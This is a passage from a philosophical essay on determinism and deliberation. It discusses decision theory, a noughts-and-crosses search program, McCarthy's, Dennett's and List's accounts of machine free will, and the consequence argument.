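The difference can be much larger. Simone is 99 per cent confident of a proposition about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. But she knows that if the proposition is true, then together with the laws of nature it determines that she will not bet. Under ordinary causal decision theory, the bet is worth about $9,900, although her winning the car would violate the laws of nature. Under Selective Causal Decision Theory, it is worth minus $10, so she should refuse.

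A determinist choosing between two shirts believes that wearing one of them would break the laws of nature, but she does not know which, so she takes both outcomes seriously. Sandgren and Williamson thus treat her ignorance much as Kapitan and Pereboom do, as what allows her to weigh both shirts. Simone, by contrast, knows which outcome to ignore.

Suzie's raising her hand is also conclusive evidence that P is false, so the procedure might look like evidential decision theory. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she ignores the $10 because trying to win it is futile, not because raising her hand would be bad news. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent does not think that finding $1,000,000 after taking both boxes would break any law, so she considers every outcome and takes both boxes.

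Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that the theory handles Ahmed's examples well and respects a kind of compatibilism. But he doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes, and that recommendation was the main reason for wanting a causal theory.

A simple case seems to justify this doubt. Suppose the agent is certain that the predictor worked out her choice from the past and the laws and could not have erred. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break the laws, as would taking one box and finding it empty. If she sets these outcomes aside, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so she should take one box, as evidential decision theorists recommend. Sandgren and Williamson could accept this case as an exception, but it is an awkward one for a determinist, who already believes that her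 choice follows from the past and the laws.

Ahmed tries to extend the problem to every Newcomb case by treating a fallible predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. Sandgren and Williamson reply that their theory cannot use this division of the possibilities because it does not specify how the outcomes depend on the agent's act.

Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure an agent must be before she sets an outcome aside. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent confident that raising her hand would break the laws if P were true, and that lowering it would break them if P were false. If setting an outcome aside requires certainty, she should still raise her hand. But if her confidence rose slightly, to certainty, she should lower it instead. They also consider requiring only high confidence, or knowledge. The question matters in practice because few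 determinists are certain of determinism.

### Can one theory handle both bets?

Selective Causal Decision Theory is not meant to deal with the scientist's bet by itself. For that, Williamson and Sandgren suggest two other remedies.

One approach is to keep both the past and the laws and consider an impossible situation, in which the scientist denies L even though L and the past entail that she affirms it. If L is true, it is still true in this situation, so her denial is false and she gets 0. Affirming L then has an expected score of 0.99 and denying it 0.01, as common sense suggests. We also consider something impossible when we ask what would follow if a program gave an output that its code and input rule out. To prevent absurd results, Williamson and Sandgren treat a situation as less relevant the more impossibilities it contains.

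Their other remedy avoids impossible situations by taking the bet to be about the laws of the actual world. If she had denied L, L would have been false in that situation but still true of the actual world, so she would have lost. As Williamson and Sandgren admit, this has the strange consequence that she loses in the imagined situation even though the theory she denies is false there.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) shows why an unusual step like this is needed. He considers every theory that scores an act by supposing that the agent does it and averaging the values of what might then be true. Most well-known versions of causal and evidential decision theory work this way.

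Suppose the scientist affirms L by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. In a second problem, she no longer cares about asserting truths. She very much wants H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million dollars, so a causal decision theorist should want her to keep her hand down. Elga proves that no theory of this form recommends raising her hand in the first problem and keeping it down in the second. His proof is as follows.

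1. If she should affirm L in the first problem, L must be more likely to be true, supposing she raises her hand, than it is to be false, supposing she keeps it down.
2. If she raises her hand and L is true, H is true. So, supposing she raises her hand, H is at least as likely as L.
3. If she should keep her hand down in the second problem, however much she wants H, then H must be at least as likely supposing she keeps it down as supposing she raises it.
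4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, L is false. So, supposing she keeps her hand down, L is at least as likely to be false as H is to be true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 imply that L is at least as likely to be false, supposing she keeps her hand down, as it is to be true, supposing she raises it. This contradicts step 1.

Ahmed and Dorr reject step 3 of the proof, as do Sandgren and Williamson in their selective theory. Someone who allows impossible situations can reject steps 2 and 4. Elga finds all the assumptions attractive and does not choose between them. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses a new account of counterfactuals to try to keep both the laws and the initial state of the universe fixed.

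Boris Kment offers another theory in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023). In Elga's rough description of an earlier version, an agent should score each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts she cannot influence. For Suzie, these facts include the past and the laws. She should therefore assume that P is false when she considers raising her hand and true when she considers lowering it, so she should lower it.

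Kment holds that whether an agent should follow causal or evidential decision theory depends on whether she thinks the facts beyond her influence determine her act. As Elga describes the proposal, an agent who is certain of determinism seems to end up with evidential decision theory, even in Newcomb's problem. For her, assuming that an act is compatible with the past and the laws amounts to assuming that she will do it. Kment takes no side on whether she can regard herself as free.

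A determinist can ignore this dispute when she chooses a shirt, since under all of these theories she should wear the warmer one if she cares only about warmth. She needs an answer only when what she cares about depends on the laws, the distant past or a prediction of her own choice. In such a case, Suzie's beliefs may be consistent and her hand may move whichever way she decides, but the conditions that allow her to deliberate do not settle whether she should count the $10.

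## How does a program with a fixed output search over alternatives?

A determinist choosing between two shirts imagines wearing each, although she believes the past has already ruled one out. We can follow every step of a simple computer program, which we can't do with her thinking. Many fixed programs, whose code and inputs determine their output, compare several possible outputs before returning one.

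### Three moves in noughts and crosses

Suppose a program is playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which two players take turns to mark squares and the first to get three in a row wins. The program plays X, and it is X's turn in this position:

| O | X | *free* |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | **O** | *free* |
| **O** | *free* | **X** |

O has the bottom left and the centre, and needs only the top right to complete a diagonal. The program looks two steps ahead, to its own move and O's reply.

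1. It lists the free squares: top right, middle right and bottom middle.
2. It takes the first square on the list, makes a copy of the board and puts an X in that square.
3. On the copy, it tries each reply that O could make. It scores the resulting position 1 if X has three in a row, −1 if O has, and 0 if neither has.
4. It gives the move the lower of these scores, since O will presumably choose the reply that is worse for X.
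5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other squares.
6. It returns the move with the highest score. If two moves tie, it returns the one that came first on the list.

| X's move | Scores after O's two replies | Score of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 0 (middle right), 0 (bottom middle) | 0 |
| Middle right | −1 (top right), 0 (bottom middle) | −1 |
| Bottom middle | −1 (top right), 0 (middle right) | −1 |

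The program returns the top right square, and from this position it will do so on every run.

In step 1, the program lists all three squares as available because the rules allow a move in each. The list leaves out the centre, which O has taken, but includes the middle right, even though the code and the position together entail that the program will not move there. The program then tries out an X in the middle right exactly as it tries one in the top right.

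A programmer who had worked out the answer could delete the other two squares from the list because the program would never choose them. The output would be the same, but only because she had compared the squares herself. Her shortened list would also be useless in any other position.

### Programs that use random numbers

A program that acts differently on different occasions can still have a fixed output for each input. Brian Tomasik describes a hypothetical robot, Willy, that can greet the experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. Willy scores each action by the greetings, bunny smiles and smashing noises it expects to result, multiplying each of these by a random number between 0 and 1, and takes the action with the highest score. It may therefore feed the bunny on one occasion and break the jar on another. But the numbers are pseudorandom, which means a fixed procedure generates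 them from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so Willy's output is fixed too if we count the seed as an input.

In principle, this is also true of the language models behind chatbots. A model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the text so far fix a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software then takes the most probable one or draws one using a pseudorandom number. The weights, the text and the seed therefore fix the whole answer, provided that the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time, which in practice it may not. Computers round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the computer is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, this difference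 can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A user can therefore get two different answers to the same question even with the random draws switched off. This does not make the computer indeterministic, since the order of the additions has its own causes, but someone who knew only the weights, the text and the seed might fail to predict the answer.

### McCarthy's simple deterministic free will

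John McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) attributes a basic kind of free will to programs that search. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, divides the mechanism that determines an agent's action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the preferred action and does it. In the noughts and crosses program, the first part lists the squares and tries out O's replies, and the second compares the scores.

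McCarthy states the theory in situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use for reasoning about actions. Its basic expression is `Result(e, s)`, which stands for the situation that would follow if event *e* occurred in situation *s*. A theory built from such expressions tells us where each event would lead, but not which event will occur. McCarthy calls it non-determinist for that reason, and not because it says anything about chance. He then adds two sentences about an agent with two possible actions:

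`Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)`

`Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2`

The symbols have these meanings:

- `actor` is the person, animal or machine that acts, `s` is its situation, and `a1` and `a2` are its two possible actions.
- `Result(a1, s)` is the situation that would follow if the actor did `a1` in `s`.
- `Prefers(actor, x, y)` means that the actor prefers situation `x` to situation `y`.
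- `Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)` is whichever of the two actions the actor chooses in `s`.
- `Does(actor, a, s)` is the event of the actor's doing action `a` in `s`.
- `Occurs(e, s)` means that event `e` actually occurs in `s`.

The first sentence means that the actor does the action it chooses. The second means that it chooses `a1` if it prefers the situation `a1` would lead to, and otherwise chooses `a2`. Adding the second sentence makes the theory deterministic, because the theory now specifies what the actor will do.

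McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to have more money. One action would leave him with $2 million and another with $1 million, so it follows that he does the first. But this conclusion depends on a premise about the second action, which he never performs. If we deleted that premise because the action won't happen, we could no longer work out which situation John prefers or derive what he does. This is how a determinist mechanism can use a non-determinist theory "as a computational device", as McCarthy puts it.

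The two theories don't contradict each other, because the situations in the non-determinist theory leave out a great deal. McCarthy points out that `Result(a1, s)`, as the agent computes it, is an approximate situation, not a full state of the world. A position in noughts and crosses includes the marks on the board but not the program's code, so it does not entail which move the program will make. In Kapitan's terms, a move to the middle right is contingent relative to the position and the rules, but not once the code is included.

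Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on its internal structure and not just on its behaviour. Noughts and crosses has few enough positions for a programmer to store a move for each one in a table. A program that looked up its moves in the table could play exactly as ours does, but McCarthy denies that it would have free will, because it would not consider alternatives. Ken Thompson wrote chess programs that play endgames with five or fewer pieces from such tables. A table for the full game would be too big, so chess programs have to look ahead.

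People also act without comparing alternatives. McCarthy notes that we often practise an action so that we can respond without stopping to think about the consequences. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has no free will in McCarthy's sense at that moment, though she may have exercised it when she chose her route.

McCarthy thinks experiments could show whether animals compare the consequences of different actions, even though nobody can read an animal's code. In the experiment he proposes, an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter sets each baffle in one of two ways, so there are 64 possible settings. If an ape practises on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it can predict the bounces.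 The ape can't just have memorised the right response to each setting, though it might have found a simpler rule that covers them all.

McCarthy uses the term "free will" broadly, and he allows philosophers who object to call this "imitation free will". He leaves out praise, blame and an agent's awareness of its own choices, which he thinks require further structure. McCarthy (2000) had already denied that free will is all or nothing. On that view, the noughts and crosses program can have a little free will while lacking most of what people have.

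### Why a planner labels its actions reachable

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) uses a similar program to explain why people feel that they could do several things. Yudkowsky starts with a simple planner. A programmer specifies a starting state, a goal, and actions that lead from one state to another. The planner labels a state "reachable" when it finds a series of actions that leads there from the start. For example, if roads run from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, Berkeley is reachable from San Jose. When the planner labels the goal reachable, the series of actions that leads there is its plan.

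The planner must begin by labelling some actions reachable without deriving this from anything else. If throwing a rock would break a window, the planner can derive that a broken window is reachable from the fact that throwing the rock is labelled reachable. But throwing the rock is a primitive action, so the planner labels it reachable at the start. If it labelled no primitive actions reachable, it would have nothing to search. The noughts and crosses program likewise lists all the legal moves before it examines any of them.

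Yudkowsky adds that nobody can write a decision algorithm that works by directly outputting the only action it can output. The algorithm has to suppose that it outputs each of several actions, and work out what would follow, before it can return one. A program can skip this search if a person or another program has already done it. For example, a program that uses McCarthy's table of stored moves doesn't compare moves itself, because someone or another program had to compare them to fill in the table.

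Yudkowsky thinks human brains plan in a roughly similar way, and that a person experiences the label "reachable" as the feeling that she can do something. Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) traces the feeling of freedom to this label and to her not yet knowing which action she will choose. He suggests that when people hear the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that all their actions except one are impossible. This seems to contradict their feeling of freedom because they mistake the label, which only reflects how they plan, for a fact about the world.

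This is a hypothesis about human psychology, and Yudkowsky supports it with an analogy, not experiments. It fits the finding of Deery, Bedke and Nichols that people think determinism conflicts with their sense of being able to choose. But that finding fits Searle's view just as well, since he thinks people experience their actions as undetermined.

A planner that uses such labels doesn't necessarily feel free, either. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their choices. The noughts and crosses program has such a stage but cannot examine it.

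McCarthy's *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) describes a robot that makes the mistake Yudkowsky attributes to people. The robot is considering whether to paint a ceiling or a stepladder first when it remembers that it is a deterministic device and concludes that it is meaningless to say it can do either. An engineer would want the robot to infer that it can paint them in either order, and then to start with the ceiling to avoid getting paint on its feet. McCarthy concludes that engineers should build compatibilist robots. He argues that a robot with a suitable notion of "can" avoids the paradox because it doesn't have to predict its own actions.

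### The Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator

Dennett introduces the Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator in *Elbow Room*, one of the books McCarthy was reviewing. This imaginary robot has various interests, and Dennett considers its opportunities real because "the critical nexus passes through its deliberation", a phrase Cohen quotes.

The noughts and crosses program seems to have such an opportunity, because it takes the position as input and its comparison of the three squares determines where the X goes. If a tournament organiser secretly replaced the program's outputs with moves from a list he wrote the night before, the program would carry out the same search, but the critical nexus would no longer pass through it. The program would be deterministic in both cases, so its determinism does not explain the loss of the opportunity.

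Dennett's *Cesta k inteligencii* (2024), the Slovak translation of a talk he gave in 1984, explains why a robot would need a notion of possibility. A robot that acts in the real world has to decide in time, so it can't gather all the information that might bear on its decision. Its designer can treat some features of the world as permanently fixed and let the robot ignore changes that don't affect its interests. The robot can track some other changes, such as the level of its food supply. But other things that matter to it will change in ways it can't follow, and it has to allow that each of them may turn out in any of several ways. Dennett points out that this possibility is epistemic, so fewer alternatives remain possible for the robot as it learns more.

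Dennett thinks the robot's own actions are among the things it can't predict in detail, because trying to would lead to an endless regress of self-monitoring. It can still make rough predictions, as Dennett does when he predicts that at breakfast the next day he will decide to drink more than zero and fewer than four cups of tea. Our much simpler program makes no predictions about itself. It could predict its move by running an exact copy of its search, but by the time it had the prediction, it would already have finished comparing the squares.

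A robot with limited time also needs a way to stop deliberating. Our program looks only two steps ahead, so it misses a win that is one step further on. If it takes the top right and O replies in the bottom middle, X can win by taking the middle right, but the program scores the position after O's reply as 0 because nobody has won yet. Dennett also worries that a robot might find two options equally good and never choose between them. He suggests giving it something like a coin to toss, and a source of pseudorandom numbers is enough. Our program avoids the problem by taking the first of the tied moves.

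### Which of the compatibilists' conditions does the program meet?

The noughts and crosses program meets Pereboom's condition of epistemic openness, since it has no beliefs about its future moves and so can't be certain of them. But a stone meets the condition for the same reason, so we learn little about the program from this. Pereboom intended the condition for agents who are already deliberating.

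The program's stored position and rules more closely resemble what Pereboom calls settled propositions, because the program holds them fixed during the search and lists only moves consistent with them. But the program does not meet Kapitan's condition. It represents the board but not its own representations, so it can't presume that those representations leave its options open.

The program in fact meets the efficacy condition. If O had been threatening to win in the middle right instead of the top right, the program would have given the middle right the highest score and returned it. But Pereboom and Nelkin require deliberators to *believe* that what they do depends on their deliberation, and the program has no beliefs about itself. Cohen's broader notion of belief doesn't change this, because it covers what an agent is committed to on reflection, and the program cannot reflect.

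Suppose the program controls a robot arm that can't reach the right-hand column. It will still return the top right, and no X will appear there. A person who knew about the arm would have excluded both squares in that column before comparing the rest. An engineer could get the program to do the same by storing the arm's range and having the program check it before making the list. The program would then use information about how the board depends on its outputs to decide which moves to search. This is a crude substitute for the belief the program lacks, that its choices will be effective, but it serves some of the same purpose.

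The inconsistency argument doesn't apply to the plain program, which has no belief about determinism. McCarthy's painting robot is closer to the determinist choosing a shirt, since it believes it is deterministic and stops comparing its options for that reason.

### Is searching a kind of deliberating?

Someone might object that a program cannot deliberate because it grasps no reasons. Lenart's *Hardwired Freedom* (2007) reports the philosopher David Cole's view that computers do not understand even the syntax of the symbols they process, let alone their meaning. On this view, a processor is a causal system whose changes happen to mirror what rules for manipulating symbols would require, but it does not follow those rules.

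Another game makes the objection clearer. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If we arrange the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the winning sets of numbers are exactly the winning lines in noughts and crosses. The same program could play this game with a different display. Its calculations are no more about diagonals than about sums, so it is hard to maintain that it takes the top right square *because* O would otherwise complete a diagonal.

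A defender of the program could reply that a single nerve cell doesn't understand anything either, although people do. Understanding may belong to a whole system rather than to its processor. The program's moves also respond to the features that give X a reason to make them, since it would have blocked a different line if O had been threatening that one instead. These are good replies to the claim that *no* program could grasp reasons, but they don't show that this one does. A robot that had to find its own electricity, and whose scores reflected how much charge it had left, would be a better candidate because its scores would at least concern something that happened to it.

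Another objection is that the program computes a maximum but makes no decision. Finding that the top right has the highest score answers the question "which move is best?", whereas Chevarie-Cossette holds that deliberation answers the question "shall I?". The same search could be part of a teaching program that shows a student the best move, and nobody would think that program had decided to make the move.

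But the playing program does make the move, and its programmer included the search for that purpose. If we count the programmer's aim, Taylor's requirement that deliberation aim at a decision to act distinguishes the playing program from the teaching program. Critics may also require a gap between finding the best option and choosing it, since people sometimes judge one thing best and do another. But someone who always did what she judged best would still make decisions, so the program is not disqualified because it lacks this gap.

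The program does lack two more important things. First, it does not work out what matters. The programmer fixed the scores for winning and losing, and McCarthy leaves a substantial theory of preference outside his paper. When Caruso chose his clothes, he may have had to decide how much he cared about looking good compared with keeping warm. Second, the program does not commit to anything. It starts a new search every turn and keeps nothing from the last one, whereas Chevarie-Cossette thinks we make decisions partly so we can plan around them. A painting robot could do better by storing its decision to paint the ceiling first and using it to work out when to fetch the paint for the ladder.

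It therefore seems reasonable to say that the noughts and crosses program does not deliberate, and that its search is one component of deliberation. This does not support Pećnjak and Anić's position, because the program, like the grocer's scales, compares alternatives even though only one outcome is possible. If deliberation also requires understanding, preferences of one's own or the ability to plan, a critic still has to show that determinism rules these out.

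## Is it true that such a program could have done something else?

The noughts and crosses program returned the top right square, although its list also contained the middle right. It returns the top right on every run from that position, so in the metaphysical sense it could not have moved to the middle right instead. But people who say that a program could have made a different move usually mean that it could have done so if something about the program or its surroundings had been different. Whether they are right depends on which differences they allow.

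### What a part of a system can bring about

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes tried to define "can" precisely enough for a program to use. They wanted a program that reasons about its own actions to be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

They treat the world as a system of automata, which are simple machines that send each other signals. At each tick of a clock, an automaton's present state and the signals reaching it determine its next state. To find out what an automaton can bring about, we imagine cutting the lines that carry its outputs and sending any signals we like along them. The automaton *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually produce it, even if the automaton itself would never send that sequence.

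Their example has three automata, all starting in state 0:

- Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state at every tick. It sends automaton 2 the signal 2 while its own state is 0, and the signal 1 after that.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays in state 0 if it starts there, and sends the signal 0 as long as it does.

| Tick | Signal from automaton 1 | Signal from automaton 3 | State of automaton 2 |
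|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and then keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. Suppose we cut the line from automaton 1 and send the signal 1 at tick 0. Automaton 2 then moves to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, although it never will. If we cut the line from automaton 3 instead, automaton 1 still sends its 2, so automaton 2 moves to 2 plus twice whatever signal we choose. Signals are never negative, so the result is at least 2, and automaton 3 cannot put automaton 2 in state 1. Automaton 1 can therefore do something that automaton 3 cannot, even though the system is completely deterministic.

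We can apply the same test to the noughts and crosses program. If we cut the connection between the program and the board and send "middle right" to the board ourselves, an X appears in the middle right, so the program could have moved there. If the program instead controls a robot arm that can't reach the right-hand column, it could not have moved there, and it can't make the top right move it actually selects either.

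This "can" depends on a thing's place in the system, not on what is inside it. A program that always takes the first free square can do everything our program can, because the test removes both programs and keeps only their connections to the board. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive when we apply it to people. If we cut a person's connection to the world at the joints, he counts as able to jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learnt. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

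We could keep narrowing the notion of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does, but the word would then be useless. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that no single notion of "can" is best, and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence.

The answer also depends on how we divide the world into parts. They imagine a Martian who looks at a room full of people and treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. They think our usual division is better because a person's head interacts with her own body much more than with other heads. They also argue, by counting the possible systems, that very few can be divided into parts that exchange only a few signals, so a system that can be divided this way is very unlikely to have a second such division.

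### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy and Hayes think this is roughly the right notion for a program that decides by reasoning. Such a program has not yet computed what it will do, so it can reasonably treat anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve as something it can do. The AI researcher David McAllester, quoted in Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005), sees no difference between his situation when he has not yet decided between two options and that of a chess program that has not finished calculating.

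McCarthy (2000) returned to the idea in a paper whose epigraph, "I can, but I won't", he credits to the four-year-old Sarah McCarthy. He expresses it in situation calculus with two sentences:

`Possible(a, s) → Can(Result(a, s), s)`

`Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(b, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(b, s)`

The first sentence means that if an action `a` is possible in a situation `s`, the agent can reach the situation that `a` would lead to. The second means that if the agent can reach that situation, and another action `b` would lead to a worse one, the agent will not do `b`. (The arrow means "if … then", `∧` means "and", `¬` means "not", and `<good` means "is not so good as".) For our program, a move to the middle right is possible, so the first sentence implies that the program can reach the resulting position. A move to the top right would lead to a better one, so the second implies that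 the program won't move to the middle right. These two conclusions are consistent.

McCarthy observes that a chess program has many choices but knows very little about them as a set. A human player can see that her position is cramped, meaning that she has few moves that aren't disastrous, and can aim to have more choices later. McCarthy wants robots to do the same. The choices he has in mind depend mainly on an agent's surroundings. He remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

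### Could the losing program have castled?

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Christopher Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who described the soldier) and Dennett (2010) trace incompatibilism partly to a confusion about possibility. They compare a deterministic universe to a computer on which two chess programs play each other repeatedly. The games differ because the programs use pseudorandom numbers. But in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they call computers "marvels of determinism" because restarting the computer will repeat the whole series of games move for move.

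Suppose a chess program loses a game in which it failed to castle, a move that shelters the king behind its pawns. Could it have castled? If we replay the game from exactly the same state, it will never castle. But if we replay it from slightly different states, for example with a different random seed, it may castle in some of them.

Taylor and Dennett think the second test is the useful one. Suppose a programmer wants to improve the losing program, so she reruns the critical moment a thousand times with different seeds. If the program castles in four hundred of these runs, it is able to find the move and was unlucky this time. If it never castles, she should look for a fault in its code. She couldn't distinguish these cases with an exact replay, because the program would fail to castle in both.

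Taylor and Dennett make a similar point about people, using J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. Austin insisted that the golfer is talking about conditions precisely as they were, but also said that further experiments might confirm the golfer's belief. Taylor and Dennett reply that no further putt will repeat the conditions precisely. If ten more putts from the same spot are evidence that he could have holed the first one, the claim must be about a range of similar conditions.

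Van Inwagen could answer that the ten putts are evidence of the golfer's general skill, and that he wanted to know whether the golfer could have holed *that* putt. This distinction is fair, since a pianist keeps her general ability to play while someone is holding her hands, but she can't play just then. Taylor and Dennett's test gives the right answer about the pianist, because she would also fail to play in slightly different conditions in which someone was holding her hands. The test can't show that an agent could have done something else with everything held fixed, and they don't intend it to.

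A more practical difficulty is deciding which states count as nearby. The noughts and crosses program uses no random numbers. If we keep its code and the position the same and vary only things like the time of day, it will return the top right in every run, so by this test it could not have moved to the middle right. If we also vary the position, so that O sometimes threatens to win in the middle right, it could have. Both answers are correct for the range of states they consider, so "it could have" has no definite meaning until that range is specified.

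### If its evaluation had favoured castling

A philosopher might prefer to specify one change, as the conditional analysis of "can" does by supposing that the agent had chosen otherwise. G. E. Moore discussed this analysis in 1912. For the chess program, the corresponding claim is that it would have castled if its evaluation had given castling the highest score. This is true of any program that works properly, and it is compatible with determinism.

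But as an account of what "can" means, the analysis has well-known counterexamples. Austin's golfer chose to hole a putt and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had chosen to, yet he could have holed it. So a person may be able to do something even when the conditional is false.

In 1968, Keith Lehrer described a man who is offered a bowl of sweets but doesn't take a red one because he has a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he had chosen a red one, he would have taken it. But his aversion prevents him from choosing one, so it seems that he can't take one either. A chess program could have a similar defect. Suppose a typing error in its code gives castling the lowest possible score in every position. The program would still castle if castling had the highest score, but its programmer would be right to complain that it can't castle.

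The obvious repair is to add that the agent could also have chosen otherwise, but this uses "could" again. If the second "could" means that the agent would have chosen otherwise if it had chosen to choose otherwise, we can ask whether it could have chosen to choose otherwise, and so on without end.

Later compatibilists have tried to specify which alternative situations count. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya and Gebharter, 2024) describes a typical version: an agent could have done otherwise if, in some sufficiently similar possible situation, she forms the desire to do otherwise and acts on it. Lehrer later proposed that the agent must not have an unfair advantage in the imagined situation over her actual one. This works well for his own example, since being free of the aversion would give the man an advantage. It also works for the program with the typing error,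 since correcting the error would give it an advantage. Deciding what counts as unfair is harder when the difference is small, such as a chess program having one more second to think.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley 2025) discusses another difficult case, taken from Alfred Mele. Whenever Norm is about to carry out an intention, Martians move his body for him with "M-rays", so smoothly that he can't tell. If he had intended something else, he would have done something else. Cyr and Gilley think Norm clearly still lacks the freedom to do otherwise, since the rays make him act exactly as he does, given what he intends. This is less clear than they suggest, because healthy nerves also make a person's arm move exactly as it does, given what she intends. If the Martians can be relied on to follow Norm's intentions, they resemble an artificial nerve. Norm is worse off than other people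 mainly because the Martians might choose to stop following his intentions.

### Possibilities at the level of the agent

The philosopher Christian List defends a stronger claim than a conditional. He thinks an agent in a deterministic world can have alternatives even if we hold her past fixed, as long as we describe that past by her beliefs, desires and plans and leave out the physics.

His argument depends on two assumptions. One is that an agent's psychological state can't differ unless the physical state of the world also differs. The other is that the same psychological state can occur with different physical states. In a simplified version of an example from Sekatskaya and Gebharter, a woman is wondering whether to have tea or coffee. Two physical states, *p* and *q*, would each amount to her wondering this. Under the laws of nature, *p* leads to her drinking tea and *q* leads to her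 drinking coffee.

| Physical state at first | Her psychological state at first | What the laws lead to |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | wondering whether to have tea or coffee | she drinks tea |
| *q* | wondering whether to have tea or coffee | she drinks coffee |

The physical histories never branch, because *p* and *q* each have only one possible future. But if we describe her only in psychological terms, her history up to now is the same in both rows and continues in two different ways. List concludes that both drinks are possible for her as an agent, and that this is the kind of possibility free will requires.

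*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) applies the idea to computers. We can describe an AI system by the binary operations in its logic gates, or by what it represents and aims at. Its representations and aims may leave open actions that the exact state of its gates rules out. List thinks the description in terms of aims is the relevant one if it explains the system best, and that such explanations assume the agent had alternatives. When political scientists explain why people voted for a party, they assume that the voters had other parties to choose from. Similarly, someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction usually wants to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping.

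On List's account, an AI system has free will if we can explain its behavior better by viewing it as an agent that has alternatives and controls what it does. He denies that a chess computer has free will, because we can describe it just as well as a device that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. He would presumably say the same of our program. But he notes in a footnote that the rule may be to move to whichever position scores highest. If we can't state that rule without mentioning the scores, perhaps we haven't removed choice from the description. He thinks the denial would no longer apply to a system so complex that the only practical way to explain it is in terms of beliefs and goals.

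List's two reasons for believing in alternatives can also lead to different conclusions. If we explain our program's move as a choice, we treat all three squares as options. But in his model of branching histories, a move to the middle right is possible only if some physical state that fits the same description of the program leads there. Every working computer that runs this code on this position returns the top right, however it arranges its memory. So there is no branch to the middle right, unless we count computers that are about to malfunction.

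The same applies to people with clear preferences. List says that he always chooses a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants but could choose otherwise. In his model, this means that some arrangement of particles would fit everything he has thought and wanted, yet lead him to order wine. Sekatskaya and Gebharter report Mele's objection that whether such an agent does the sensible thing would then depend on microscopic facts outside the agent's control. List replies that many acts are possible but only some are rational. That explains why nobody expects him to order wine, but it doesn't give him control over which arrangement of particles he has.

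### Are the past and the laws still fixed?

Cyr and Gilley argue that List has not escaped the consequence argument, which is meant to show that determinism rules out leeway. They set out van Inwagen's best-known version of it. Let P describe the whole world at some time in the distant past, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be any truth about what somebody does. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and nobody has ever had any choice about whether it is. The argument uses two rules:

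- **Alpha:** If *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*.
- **Beta:** If N*p* and N(if *p*, then *q*), then N*q*.

The steps are as follows.

1. Necessarily, if P and L are both true, then Q is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true.
3. N(if P, then if L then Q), by Alpha.
4. NP, because the past is fixed.
5. N(if L, then Q), by Beta from steps 3 and 4.
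6. NL, because the laws are fixed.
7. NQ, by Beta from steps 5 and 6.

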